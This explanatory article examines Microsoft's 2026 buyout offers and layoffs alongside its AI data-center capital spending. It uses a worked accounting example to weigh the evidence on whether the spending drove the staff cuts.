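# Microsoft's AI data-center spending and its 2026 staff buyouts

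## The October 2026 buyout offer and the accounting terms behind the debate

Microsoft, the American software and cloud-computing company, had about 223,000 full-time employees in mid-2026. On 26 October it offered roughly 60,000 of them a buyout, meaning severance if they chose to leave. In a buyout, unlike a layoff, the employer decides only who is eligible, and each eligible employee chooses whether to go. Microsoft named this one the Voluntary Exit Offer, or the October offer for short.

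Microsoft made the offer in a year of very heavy spending on data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, and reporters mentioned the two together from the start. ABC News' *Microsoft offers quarter of global workforce voluntary buyouts* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the company made its offer "as the software giant spends heavily on artificial intelligence". Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer*, used similar wording for the trade publication CRN and added that Microsoft expected to spend $175 billion on capital projects. "As" means only that the two happened at the same time, but many readers probably took it to mean "because". OPB's *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to a quarter of its workforce* (2026), a public-radio report from the Pacific Northwest, reports that a Microsoft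 spokesperson denied that AI was driving the buyouts.

Readers need the terms of the buyout offer and some basic accounting to judge whether Microsoft's employees are leaving to help pay for data centers or only leaving while the company builds them. The accounting matters because companies record a dollar of pay very differently from a dollar of equipment.

### The terms of the October offer

Amy Coleman, Microsoft's executive vice president and chief people officer, announced the offer in a memo to staff, "Introducing a Voluntary Exit Offer", which the company also posted on its public blog. She described it as a time-limited offer that gave people already thinking of leaving "a new choice to make that transition now with support". Millward noticed that the memo did not mention AI.

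To be eligible for the buyout, an employee had to be based in Canada, India, the United Kingdom or the United States, rank at level 70 or below, and work in a team whose leaders had decided to take part. Age, length of service and performance ratings did not affect eligibility. Microsoft's numbered grading scale starts at 59 for entry-level jobs, according to *Microsoft’s 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers* (John, 2026), so the ceiling of 70 excluded very few people. General managers and some employees with vice president in their title qualified, but corporate vice presidents did not, according to *Microsoft buyouts* (Stan, 2026).

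Microsoft confirmed the figure of 60,000 to several news organizations. That is 26.9% of 223,000 employees, a share rounded to "27%" in some headlines and "a quarter" in others. The 223,000 is a count from 30 June, and Microsoft cut about 4,800 jobs a week later. Excluding those jobs and assuming no new hiring, the share would be slightly higher, at 27.5%.

*Microsoft makes new ‘voluntary exit’ offer* (Bishop, 2026) reported on the day of the offer that those who accept get the equivalent of Microsoft's standard severance. Stan lists the parts: an amount of base pay that depends on length of service and level, continued vesting of stock (shares already granted that become the employee's property in stages), healthcare for a fixed period, and help finding a new job. The package varies by country, and Microsoft emailed each eligible person their individual figures.

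Employees who accept the offer leave on 31 December. Stan put the deadline for deciding in the first week of December. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft staff have until 9 December to decide on exit offer*, reported that British staff had until the 9th, so the date may differ between countries.

Which teams took part is less certain, because Microsoft has published no list. A source told Reuters that the offer covered finance, human resources, the Xbox games business, Windows + Devices, a group called AI experiences, and Copilot, the company's AI assistant, but not marketing, the commercial business or security. Sources gave The Verge a similar list that also included CoreAI (the group that makes Microsoft's tools for AI developers) and excluded quantum computing. Microsoft confirmed that the sales organization, some engineering groups and some corporate functions were not participating, and a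 spokesperson said that some data-center employees were also ineligible. The two leaked lists agree on most teams, and both include some of the employees who build Microsoft's AI products.

About 60,000 employees, a quarter of Microsoft's staff, are eligible for the October buyout. Millward calculated that 18,000 people, about 8% of the company, would leave if the offer proved as popular as the spring buyout. That was a reasonable first estimate, but the spring buyout paid better and went to employees late in their careers, so its acceptance rate is a poor guide to what a 30-year-old engineer offered ordinary severance will do. Microsoft forecasts that fewer than 5% of those eligible will accept, which would be under 3,000 people.

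It is not yet known how many people left under the October offer or how much money it saved, so any figures for these are still forecasts. When Devadasan (2026) wrote about the offer on 4 December, in *Microsoft offers exit packages to 60,000 employees*, the company's forecast was the only figure available and the British deadline was five days away.

### The cuts that came before it

Microsoft had been reducing staff for a year and a half by then. It cut about 6,000 jobs in May 2025 and about 9,000 more in July, for the total of 15,000 that most reports quote for that year. The company never published the July number. It said only that the round came to about 4% of its workforce of a year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported, and 4% of 228,000 is a little over 9,000. Those layoffs affected Xbox, sales and other divisions. Phil Spencer, then head of Xbox, told staff that the games business was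 following the rest of Microsoft in removing layers of management.

Microsoft then announced a voluntary retirement program (the spring program) to employees in the United States on 23 April 2026. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026) reported the news that day and put the size at 7% of 125,000 American employees, or about 8,750 people. The company had never done a buyout on that scale. Some later reports, including the Associated Press story, date the program to May, probably because Microsoft did not send the details to eligible employees and their managers until 7 May, a date given in Fortune's (2026) coverage of the memo.

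To qualify, an employee's age and years of service at Microsoft had to add up to at least 70, so a 52-year-old with 18 years at the company qualified. This total is unrelated to the level 70 in the October offer, which is a rank. The program was open to employees up to level 67, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s Voluntary Retirement Offer* reported, and excluded anyone on a sales incentive plan. Eligible employees had 30 days to decide.

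According to People Matters, a human-resources news site, the program's severance scale gave employees at level 64 one week of base pay for every six months worked and employees at levels 65 to 67 two weeks, with a cap of 39 weeks for everyone. An employee at level 66 therefore reached the cap after just under ten years, and one at level 64 after nineteen and a half. Employees also received six months of stock vesting, or twelve if they had at least 24 years of unbroken service, and an extended right to health coverage.

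More than 30% of eligible employees accepted, according to Coleman's memo of 6 July 2026, *The latest in our company transformation*. Millward put the number of people retiring at around 3,000, which is consistent with the memo because it would be about 34% of the 8,750 eligible. A few weeks later, in its results for the quarter that ended in June, Microsoft said the program had cost less than it expected. Perhaps fewer people accepted than it had planned for, or perhaps their payouts were smaller.

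The July memo mainly announced another layoff, of around 4,800 roles, or about 2.1% of Microsoft's global workforce, mostly in its commercial organization and Xbox. Microsoft was also handing four game studios over to new management. Coleman told staff that the eliminated roles "are not being replaced by AI", then added that AI was changing how people at the company worked and could now automate some of their daily tasks. Coleman also warned of "more changes ahead" and said Microsoft would keep considering voluntary programs to reduce the need for layoffs. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that the spring program had reduced the size of the July layoff.

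Given that memo, the October offer looks much less sudden than it did in the headlines. Microsoft had already tried a buyout on a small group, reported that nearly a third accepted, and written that it would consider more buyouts. In October, Coleman said the new offer "builds on what we learned earlier this year". It went to seven times as many people, in four countries instead of one, on less generous terms.

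The layoffs of 2025, the spring program and the July cut removed about 23,000 people in fourteen months. Microsoft's headcount fell by only 5,000 between June 2025 and June 2026, from 228,000 to 223,000, even though the company laid off 9,000 people in July 2025 alone. It must have been adding people in some places while removing them in others. An argument about savings on pay therefore needs to use the net change in headcount rather than total departures, because replacing an employee with another at the same salary saves nothing on pay.

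### How a salary and a server reach the accounts

Suppose a small company, Alder Maps, sells map software. Its customers pay it $1,000,000 a year in cash. It spends $600,000 a year, also in cash, on running costs such as salaries, rent, advertising and bookkeeping. These are its **operating expenses**. Subtracting them from revenue leaves $400,000 of operating income, which is the profit from the business itself before interest and tax. The **operating margin** is operating income as a share of revenue, which is 40% for Alder.

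Alder now has $120,000 to spend and is choosing between a mapmaker on a one-year contract and a server it expects to use for four years.

If Alder hires the mapmaker, the $120,000 is another operating expense. Alder pays it during the year and subtracts all of it from that year's revenue. Operating income drops to $280,000 and the margin to 28%. Both return to their earlier levels when the contract ends.

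If Alder buys the server, the $120,000 is **capital expenditure** (capex), which is money spent on an asset that will last more than a year. Alder pays the supplier the full price on delivery but doesn't subtract it all from that year's profit. The server will be in use for four years, so accountants spread the cost over those years. Alder divides the price by four and subtracts $30,000 a year, a charge called **depreciation**. Operating income is $370,000 and the margin is 37% in each of the four years.

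In year one, the server reduces Alder's profit by much less than the mapmaker does, but the two have the same effect on its **free cash flow**, which is the cash a company's operations bring in minus the cash it pays for property and equipment. With the mapmaker, Alder's operations bring in $280,000 and it buys no equipment, so its free cash flow is $280,000. With the server, its operations bring in $400,000, because depreciation is an accounting entry and doesn't involve a cash payment. Subtracting the $120,000 Alder paid for the server leaves the same free cash flow of $280,000.

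| | Neither | One-year mapmaker | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income, year 1 | $400,000 | $280,000 | $370,000 |
| Operating margin, year 1 | 40% | 28% | 37% |
| Free cash flow, year 1 | $400,000 | $280,000 | $280,000 |
| Operating income, each of years 2 to 4 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $370,000 |
| Operating margin, each of years 2 to 4 | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Free cash flow, each of years 2 to 4 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
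| Operating income, four years together | $1,600,000 | $1,480,000 | $1,480,000 |

Over the four years the mapmaker and the server cost exactly the same. What differs is when the cost shows up in profit.

Most employees stay longer than a year, of course, and a company that is building data centers does not buy one round of servers and stop. A second version of the example comes closer to the argument about Microsoft. Say that one of the people already on Alder's payroll, at $120,000 a year, leaves and is not replaced, and that Alder spends the same $120,000 on a new server every year from then on. (Leave out severance, which would be a single charge around the time of the departure.)

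Free cash flow does not change, because each year Alder saves $120,000 in salary and pays the same amount to a hardware supplier.

Profit, by contrast, rises at first and then falls back. In the first year, Alder replaces a $120,000 salary expense with $30,000 of depreciation, so operating income rises by $90,000 to $490,000, and the margin goes from 40% to 49%. Operating income falls to $460,000 in the second year, when there are two servers to depreciate, and to $430,000 in the third. By the fourth year, Alder is depreciating four servers at $30,000 each, which equals the salary it dropped, and operating income is back at $400,000. It stays there as long as Alder buys one server a year, because each new server replaces one whose four years of depreciation have ended. If Alder buys more servers every year, depreciation keeps rising but always stays below the cash the company is paying out.

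This is why "Microsoft is cutting staff to pay for data centers" can mean two things. It can mean that the company needs cash for construction now and can free some up by reducing payroll. It can also mean that depreciation on what Microsoft has already built is growing and will lower its margin (profit as a share of revenue) unless managers cut another cost, such as payroll. Low free cash flow would support the first meaning, while a falling operating margin, or managers who plainly fear one, would support the second. Alder has little reason to complain about its margin in its first year of buying servers, even if it is short of cash.

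Real accounts are more complicated than Alder's. The depreciation charge depends on the company's judgment of how long an asset will last. If Alder had assumed six years instead of four, the same server would have reduced its profit by $20,000 a year. Depreciation on computers that serve paying customers usually counts as cost of revenue, while most of the pay of office staff counts as operating expenses. A company subtracts both to calculate operating income. Technology companies also pay their employees partly in stock, which lowers profit without using up cash as a salary does, so an engineer's departure frees less cash than the total cost of employing that engineer.

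Alder bought its server outright, but Microsoft also leases some of what it uses. Its headline capex figure includes certain long leases, known as finance leases, which it pays for over many years, so the figure can include money Microsoft has not yet paid.

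## What the $175 billion figure measures

The $175 billion figure in many reports on the October offer was Microsoft's forecast of its capital expenditure for calendar year 2026. The forecast was $190 billion in April, and two days after the offer Microsoft lowered it again, to about $170 billion.

Microsoft seems to have kept building data centers at much the same pace, despite the decline across those three numbers. A change in lease accounting explains the $15 billion drop in July, and late deliveries explain the $5 billion drop in October.

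### From $190 billion to $170 billion

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, gave the $190 billion forecast on a call with investors on 29 April (Microsoft, 2026), six days after the company announced the spring program.

On a 29 July call, Hood reduced the forecast to about $175 billion and said Microsoft would now assume that its data centers and office buildings last 25 years instead of 15 (Microsoft, 2026). The change slows depreciation a little. It has a larger effect on capex, because some future data-center leases will be classified as operating leases instead of finance leases, and Microsoft leaves operating leases out of its capex figure.

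The length of a building's life matters because US accounting rules treat a lease as a finance lease when it closely resembles a purchase. One test is whether the lease covers most of the asset's remaining life, which companies commonly take to mean at least 75%. A lease on a new building meets that test at about 11 years if the building's life is 15 years, and at nearly 19 years if its life is 25.

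Alder Maps, the invented map company, rents a small new data center for 15 years at $100,000 a year. If Alder expects the building to last 15 years, the lease covers the building's whole life, so it is a finance lease. The 15 payments add up to $1,500,000, but money due later is worth less than money due now, so at 5% interest they are worth about $1,040,000 today. Alder adds that whole amount to its capex when the lease starts.

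If Alder expects the building to last 25 years, the lease covers only 60% of that time. Assuming none of the other tests in the rules makes it a finance lease, it is an operating lease, so Alder adds nothing to capex and records the rent as a running cost.

| | Building lasts 15 years | Building lasts 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the building's life under lease | 100% | 60% |
| Type of lease | Finance | Operating |
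| Capex when the lease starts | about $1,040,000 | $0 |
| Rent paid each year | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Rent paid over 15 years | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |

Alder uses the same building and pays the same rent either way. Microsoft's forecast fell in July for the same reason. Hood told investors that the company's investment plans for 2026 "remain unchanged" apart from the effect of the longer lives. CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives, reported the reduction as an accounting change and quoted Morningstar analyst Dan Romanoff, who did not consider it controversial.

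Outsiders largely cannot verify Hood's claim of "unchanged" because Microsoft has not said which leases moved, but the size of the change is believable. Microsoft started $10.3 billion of finance leases in the first half of 2026 and another $7.4 billion between July and September, even under the new assumption. If another $15 billion dropped out of the second half, the company must originally have expected at least $22 billion of finance leases in those six months, more than double the first-half total.

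That would be a big jump, but Microsoft had $329.1 billion of data-center leases that had not yet started, up from $92.7 billion a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates driven by AI revenue surpasses US100 bln*. The leases have terms of one to 20 years and will start at various times up to fiscal year 2033. BTW Media pointed out that the total is neither current debt nor part of this year's capex. Microsoft does not disclose how much of it will start each year.

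The October reduction had a different cause. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Microsoft had forecast capex of more than $50 billion for July to September, but the actual figure was $45.2 billion. On 28 October, Hood attributed the shortfall to the late arrival of some "third-party capacity", which is computing power that Microsoft rents from other companies (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026, on the financial-data site ROIC.ai). Some of the late contracts were for GPUs, the chips that do most AI work.

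Rented chips can affect capex because Microsoft records the full value of a finance lease in the quarter when the lease starts. If the supplier is a few months late, the whole amount moves to a later quarter. Hood expected the delayed deliveries between January and June 2027, so they no longer count toward the 2026 total but have not been canceled.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) relayed Bloomberg and CNBC reports that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud companies. It also reported that IREN, which sells AI cloud computing, had moved a revenue target of more than $4 billion a year into 2027. So some of the delayed capacity could go to a different supplier or arrive even later.

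Nothing in the October call suggests that Microsoft wanted less computing power. Hood said demand still exceeded supply. The company added 24 data centers between July and September, slightly more than its average of 22 a quarter over the previous fiscal year, although the count is a crude measure because data centers vary greatly in size. Under the lease accounting Microsoft used in April, its October forecast would have been around $185 billion.

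### Which year the forecast covers

News outlets disagree about which year the forecast covers. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that the $170 billion was for calendar 2026. *微软破局“AI烧钱恐慌”！Q4业绩全线超预期* (2026), published by the Chinese financial website 金融界, described the July change as a cut in the forecast for fiscal year 2027, which runs from July 2026 to June 2027.

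The $175 billion figure covers a calendar year, not fiscal 2027. Hood said "calendar year" on all three calls, and the quarterly figures confirm it. The two are easy to confuse because Hood gave the figure four weeks into fiscal 2027, immediately after describing an accounting change that took effect at the start of that fiscal year.

| Quarter of 2026 | Capex | Of which finance leases | Cash paid for property and equipment |
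|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $31.9 billion | $4.7 billion | $30.9 billion |
| April to June | $41.0 billion | $5.6 billion | $35.8 billion |
| July to September | $45.2 billion | $7.4 billion | $39.4 billion |
| October to December (forecast) | over $50 billion | no forecast | no forecast |

Subtracting the figures for the other three quarters ($41.0 billion, $45.2 billion and $50 billion) from $170 billion leaves about $34 billion for January to March. Microsoft's actual figure was $31.9 billion. The gap arises because "over $50 billion" is a minimum for the last quarter. If Microsoft spends $51.9 billion in that quarter, the year's total will be exactly $170 billion.

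The figure does not match fiscal 2027 spending. Capex in the first two quarters already comes to more than $95 billion, so a total of $170 billion would leave less than $75 billion for January to June 2027. Quarterly capex would have to fall by about 25% from its level in late 2026. But Hood said in October that capex should accelerate in the first half of 2027 as Microsoft buys more processors and the late deliveries arrive.

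On the April call, UBS analyst Karl Keirstead similarly calculated that the $190 billion forecast required perhaps $120 billion of capex in the second half of the calendar year. Hood answered without correcting the period he used.

For fiscal 2027, Microsoft has said only that capex will grow. If spending in the second half of that year matches the first half, the total will be above $190 billion.

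Employees who accept the October buyout offer leave on 31 December 2026, so Microsoft will start saving on their pay in January 2027, after the period that the $170 billion covers. It would be more accurate to compare those savings with data-center spending in 2027, which has no official figure and will probably be higher.

### What the money buys

Microsoft divides its capex into short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs, and long-lived assets, which include land, data-center buildings and finance leases on large sites. In the September quarter, about three quarters of capex, or $34 billion, went to short-lived assets and about $11 billion to long-lived ones.

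A year earlier, short-lived assets made up a much smaller share of spending. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent firm that follows the company, reported capex of $34.9 billion for July to September 2025, roughly half of it for CPUs and GPUs. So in twelve months, spending on short-lived assets roughly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion, while spending on long-lived assets fell from about $17 billion to $11 billion.

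The new lease accounting probably also explains some of that fall. A data-center lease that becomes an operating lease no longer counts as capex, which lowers the long-lived share even if Microsoft moves into just as many buildings. But the growth in chip spending is much too large for the lease change to explain, and the short-lived share had already reached two thirds by early 2026, before the change.

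Higher prices account for part of the growth. Hood said in April that about $25 billion of the $190 billion forecast came from more expensive components. Memory chips accounted for much of that increase, and in October Hood again mentioned higher memory and storage costs, which she expected to continue into 2027. If the $25 billion estimate still holds, about 15% of the $170 billion reflects higher prices rather than additional computing power.

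A budget mostly for chips is also easier to change than one mostly for buildings. When an analyst asked in July how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry built too much, Hood replied that CPUs and GPUs have relatively short lead times, so the company could slow purchases if demand weakened. She said it could also change the timing of much of its construction.

Microsoft probably has less of this flexibility over the next few months than Hood's answer suggests. Its annual report for fiscal 2026 lists $169 billion of purchase commitments due in fiscal 2027, on top of $30 billion of construction commitments. The purchase commitments are mainly for data centers, and some are "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it takes the goods. Microsoft could still decide to buy fewer chips for 2028, but it had committed to much of its 2027 spending months before the October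 offer.

### How much of it is for AI

Microsoft does not say how much of its capital spending is for AI. Its annual report describes spending on cloud services, AI training and "other infrastructure", as well as computer systems for its own sales, support and administrative staff. Some of the money replaces old servers. Directions on Microsoft noted that the company has also stopped disclosing how much AI contributes to the growth of Azure, its cloud-computing business. There is therefore no obvious way to estimate AI's share of the spending from revenue.

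Counting only GPUs would not give a good estimate either. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors in July that CPUs are "just as important as GPUs" for running AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. But a CPU that runs an agent can later run a customer's payroll database. Microsoft designs its data centers so that it can move capacity between uses like this.

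AI is very likely the main reason for the increase, given how much of the growth is in chips and how often Hood and Nadella mentioned demand for AI products. But Microsoft's disclosures don't show that the entire $170 billion is AI spending. The figure also leaves out a good deal of AI infrastructure, because rent on a data center under an operating lease never appears in capex, even if the building is full of GPUs.

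### Earlier years for comparison

Microsoft's annual report gives the cash it paid for property and equipment in each fiscal year:

- $44.5 billion in fiscal 2024
- $64.6 billion in fiscal 2025
- $115.9 billion in fiscal 2026

The yearly amount therefore grew to 2.6 times its earlier level in two years. In early 2025, according to CIO Dive, Microsoft promised $80 billion of infrastructure investment for the fiscal year ending that June. The forecast for calendar 2026 is more than twice that, and a little less than a quarter of the $700 billion or more that Herrera expected Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta to spend combined that year.

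The $170 billion includes finance leases, so these cash totals are not directly comparable with it. Microsoft's headline capex in fiscal 2026 was $145.3 billion ($34.9 billion, $37.5 billion, $31.9 billion and $41.0 billion in the four quarters), which is $29 billion more than the cash it paid for property and equipment. Most of the gap comes from finance leases, and some comes from equipment the company had received but not yet paid for.

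Comparing $170 billion with the $115.9 billion of cash would suggest a rise of 47%. The rise from the $145.3 billion is 17%, although those two periods share six months and the new lease accounting lowers the later figure.

Both measures also leave out some cash that went toward the build-out. Microsoft's "other investing" outflows rose by $22.2 billion in fiscal 2026, "primarily to facilitate the purchase of components". Some of that money should come back, since at the end of June the company recorded $27.8 billion owed to it from arrangements for buying server parts.

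## The case that data-center spending drove the buyouts

Microsoft paid $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment between July and September 2026. Less than four weeks after the end of September, it offered one in four employees severance to leave. It is natural to suspect that Microsoft wants to save on pay because it is spending so much on data centers, and many reporters who covered the offer wrote something similar.

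It is reasonable to suspect that data-center spending drove the buyouts, but reporters appear to have inferred that motive themselves. The spokespeople and unnamed sources they cited in October talked about who was eligible, how many people that was and what they would receive.

### How the October coverage worded the link

Some news reports mentioned the buyouts and the AI spending together without saying that one caused the other. One example is Chapman's Associated Press story, *Microsoft offers a quarter of its global workforce voluntary buyouts* (2026). The Winnipeg Free Press ran it under a headline that ended "as AI spending accelerates", while ABC News used a headline that didn't mention AI. CBS News' *Microsoft offers buyouts to 60,000 workers as it pours money into AI* also joins the two with "as", and so does John's article in Fortune, in which the offer "comes as the company pours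 money into AI data centers".

A reporter can use "as" to mention the buyouts and the AI spending together without knowing Microsoft's reasons, because both are public facts. Tom's Hardware's *60,000 Microsoft employees offered voluntary buyouts as AI buildout costs bite* is a borderline case, because it also uses "as", but "bite" means that the costs are hurting Microsoft financially.

Other outlets stated a motive outright. Bloomberg's story, which The Straits Times ran as *Microsoft to offer buyouts to 60,000 workers in latest cost cut* (2026), described the buyouts as "part of the company's efforts to trim costs" and to retool its workforce for AI. Fortune's *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift* (Herrera, 2026) said Microsoft "has been cutting headcount to trim costs while investing billions" in data centers. The full headline of Engadget's *Microsoft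 reportedly offers voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees* (Bonk, 2026) called the offer "an attempt to trim costs".

A company can want lower costs for many reasons besides paying for data centers, but Tuoi Tre News' *Microsoft offers buyouts to around 60,000 employees to contain costs* (2026), published in Vietnam, described Microsoft as looking to "contain costs and help fund its massive AI investments". CNA's *Microsoft offers buyouts to around 60,000 employees to contain costs* (2026) has the same headline and a Reuters photograph, so Reuters probably wrote both articles.

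Microsoft said that it was offering buyouts, but the later part of the Tuoi Tre sentence, about funding AI, has no source. A hurried reader could attribute both to Microsoft because the sentence begins "Microsoft said on Monday".

A few reports attributed the link to people outside Microsoft. In Fortune's April coverage of the spring program, a lawyer named Moran, speaking of employers in general, said buyouts were growing more popular because AI and financial pressures had led businesses to decide they needed fewer employees. John wrote that some economists see the October offer as part of a shift in big technology companies toward fewer workers and more equipment, which could be true whatever Microsoft's managers intended.

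Deutscher (2026), in *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to 60,000 employees amid AI investments*, was the most open about guessing. Writing for SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, Deutscher suggested that the job cuts "may be part of an effort" to free up money for data centers. That is about as much as the public evidence allowed anyone to write on 26 October. (The same paragraph puts Microsoft's capex for 2026 at $175 million, which should be billion.)

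Several of these outlets did cite sources. John relayed what an unnamed source had told Reuters, and TechSpot's *Microsoft is offering voluntary buyouts to about 60,000 employees* attributed the size of the eligible group to CNBC's sources.

| News organization | Whom it cited on the October offer | What they supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | Coleman's public memo | The four countries, and the fact that this kind of offer was new |
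| Bloomberg, in The Straits Times | A Microsoft spokesperson | Who was eligible, the type of severance, a forecast of much lower uptake than in the spring |
| Reuters | An unnamed source | Which teams were taking part |
| CNBC | Unnamed sources | The figure of about 60,000 |
| Fortune, in Herrera | A Microsoft spokesperson | Severance terms, including at least eight weeks' pay in the US, and uptake of 3% to 5% at other companies |
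| Tom's Hardware | CNBC's report | The size of the offer and who could take it |

None of this is evidence of motive. The reporters could still be right, because people who cover a company for years learn how its budgets work, and Bloomberg in particular has had good sources at Microsoft. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Planning Thousands More Job Cuts Aimed at Salespeople* (2025) described the July 2025 layoffs about two weeks before they happened. But those sources talked about timing and which teams would lose people, and the story linked the layoffs to AI only with the word "amid". Bloomberg's October story gave no sign that anyone inside Microsoft had told its reporters the buyouts were meant to save money.

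### From committed spending to payroll

Reporters who stated a motive seldom set out the reasoning behind it. In full, the argument runs like this:

1. Microsoft has already committed to much of its data-center spending for the next year. (Documented.)
2. That spending uses up cash now and adds to costs for years afterward. (Documented.)
3. Investors watch profit margins, so executives want to protect them. (Partly documented.)
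4. Payroll is a large cost that managers can change within months. (Documented.)
5. Microsoft's managers therefore looked for savings in payroll, and the buyouts were one result. (Inferred.)

Alder Maps, the invented map company with $1,000,000 of sales, signs a contract to buy one $120,000 server every year, and its investors expect its operating margin to stay at 40%. By the fourth year, depreciation has reached $120,000 a year and the margin has fallen to 28%. Alder can't cancel the servers, so the quickest way back to 40% is to part with a mapmaker who earns $120,000.

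The evidence for Microsoft's commitments is good, since it had committed to $169 billion of purchases for fiscal 2027 well before the October offer. The second step of the argument hardly needs defending, and rising prices have increased the bill. The Associated Press reported that the industry's rush to build data centers had pushed up the cost of memory chips, processors and electricity, so Microsoft and its rivals are partly bidding against each other.

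Pressure from shareholders explains the spring program much better than the October offer. In late April, around the time of the spring program, Microsoft's shares had lost nearly a quarter of their value since October 2025, according to Tech Brew's *Microsoft's buyout math*. That decline gave executives a strong reason to show restraint on costs. By the time of the October offer, the shares had hit a record, according to the Associated Press, and Herrera put their rise over the previous six months at about 25%. Investors may have been happy partly because Microsoft had been controlling its payroll.

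Microsoft can cut payroll quickly. Employees who accept the October offer will leave 66 days after Microsoft announced it, whereas some of the company's data-center leases last 20 years. Buyouts also have an advantage over layoffs. Moran told Fortune that an employer planning layoffs may have to evaluate each person's skills and performance to avoid lawsuits, while a voluntary program lets it cut staff without telling anyone that their work is poor.

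The disadvantage of buyouts is that the employer doesn't decide how many people leave. A manager who has to save a particular sum by a particular date would do better with layoffs, which Microsoft used in July to cut 4,800 roles. A Microsoft spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company would in some cases try to keep top talent who opted for the buyout. This will presumably reduce the savings, because the most valued people tend to be expensive.

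EMARKETER's *Microsoft to trim workforce with voluntary buyouts while channeling billions into AI* argued that the high bar for the spring program suggested Microsoft was interested in easing out long-serving, higher-paid employees without the bad publicity of mass layoffs. That seems right. A rule that adds age to years of service picks out people with high salaries, and a company that wanted to save the most from each departure might well choose one. Microsoft dropped the rule in October. The new offer is open even to a 25-year-old in their first job, as long as their team is taking part, so it doesn't target higher-paid employees as the spring program did.

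Nobody has documented the last step, and the Alder example shows why it doesn't follow automatically. Suppose the new servers attract enough customers to raise Alder's sales from $1,000,000 to $1,200,000, with no other change in its running costs. Its costs, including depreciation, are now $720,000, which leaves $480,000 of operating income. The margin is back at 40%, so Alder doesn't need to cut the mapmaker's job to restore it.

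Microsoft is plainly hoping for the same result on a larger scale. Deutscher noted that its revenue rose 18% to $90.01 billion in the June quarter, and remarked that it was odd for a company to trim its headcount after results that strong. Microsoft could also borrow, accept a lower margin for a few years, or order fewer chips for 2028. So for the argument to hold, Microsoft's managers must have believed that growth would not cover the rising costs, and must have preferred cutting payroll to the alternatives. That may well be true, but the evidence would have to come from inside the company, for example from a budget that tied a payroll target to data-center spending.

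The argument explains Microsoft's hiring over several years more convincingly than it explains one buyout offer. Microsoft had about 144,000 employees in 2019 and about 228,000 in 2024, according to an interview with Joseph Phillips, an economist at Seattle University. Bloomberg reported that headcount had been largely flat since 2022, about when Microsoft began spending heavily on AI, and that this spending was "squeezing budgets and hiring elsewhere in the company". If both are right, nearly all of the growth came before the heavy spending began. If Microsoft had kept hiring at its earlier pace, it would now be paying tens of thousands more people.

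Holding headcount flat for four years would have saved far more than a buyout that fewer than 3,000 people are expected to accept. On this reading, the October offer is a small part of a long effort to keep payroll from growing while the data-center budget multiplies.

But 2022 was a turning point for other reasons. Meta's headcount also peaked late that year and has since fallen by more than 20,000. Technology companies had hired very quickly during the pandemic and might have stopped around then even if nobody had built AI data centers. The flat line fits this explanation about as well as it fits Bloomberg's.

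The timing of individual announcements is even weaker evidence that the spending drove the buyouts. EMARKETER noted that the spring program directly followed Microsoft's announcement that it would spend $18 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure in Australia, on top of an earlier $10 billion commitment in Japan. But Microsoft spends more than $30 billion a quarter on capital projects, so almost anything it does will come shortly after it has announced a large one.

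### Meta's memo and the Oracle comparison

Meta gave this kind of reason in writing. In a memo on 23 April 2026, the day Microsoft announced the spring program, Meta's chief people officer, Janelle Gale, told staff that the company would cut about 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its workforce, starting on 20 May. It would also leave 6,000 open roles unfilled. Gale wrote that the cuts were part of a continuing effort to run Meta more efficiently and "to allow us to offset the other investments we're making". *Meta, Microsoft look to trim workforces amid heavy AI spending* (Wagner and Ford, 2026) quotes the memo, which Bloomberg reviewed.

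That sentence doesn't mention AI. Wagner and Ford wrote that Meta had "alluded" to its AI spending, while Tech Brew reported that Meta had cited the cost of its AI investments. Both are very likely right about what Gale meant. Meta was planning up to $135 billion of capex for the year, according to EMARKETER, and no other investment there seems large enough to need offsetting. But Gale also gave efficiency as a reason, so the memo is not evidence that Meta cut all 8,000 jobs to pay for data centers.

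Wagner and Ford also attributed this motive to Microsoft, writing in their opening sentence that both companies were trimming staff to streamline their operations and "offset heavy spending on artificial intelligence". The word "offset" was Gale's, whose memo was their source for Meta, and they quoted nothing similar from Microsoft. Their Microsoft sources were a memo in which Coleman wrote about pace and simplifying, and a person familiar with the planning, who told them what share of US staff was eligible and that Microsoft had never done buyouts on this scale.

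A senior executive at Meta, which has a similar budget to Microsoft's, told employees that cutting their jobs would help offset the company's investments. This answers the objection that payroll savings are too small to matter to a company spending well over $100 billion a year on equipment. Even thousands of departures would cover only a small part of that bill, but managers evidently do look to payroll to help offset it.

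It is harder to infer Microsoft's own reasons from this. Meta chose how many jobs to cut and could plan around the savings, whereas Microsoft let employees decide whether to leave in both of its 2026 programs, and in October it forecast that few would. Companies willing to say they are cutting jobs to pay for AI may also differ from those that aren't. Microsoft could have given the same explanation as Meta on the same day, but it gave a different one. That counts only slightly against the argument, since few employers would want to tell their staff that they were cutting jobs to pay for chips.

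Oracle, the database and cloud company, often comes up alongside Meta, but there is less evidence about its motive. EMARKETER, citing CNBC, reported that Oracle's layoffs, which began in March and affected tens of thousands of people, came "as investors scrutinize its AI spending". The Associated Press also used "as" about Microsoft, but the word doesn't show that AI spending caused Oracle's layoffs or Microsoft's buyouts.

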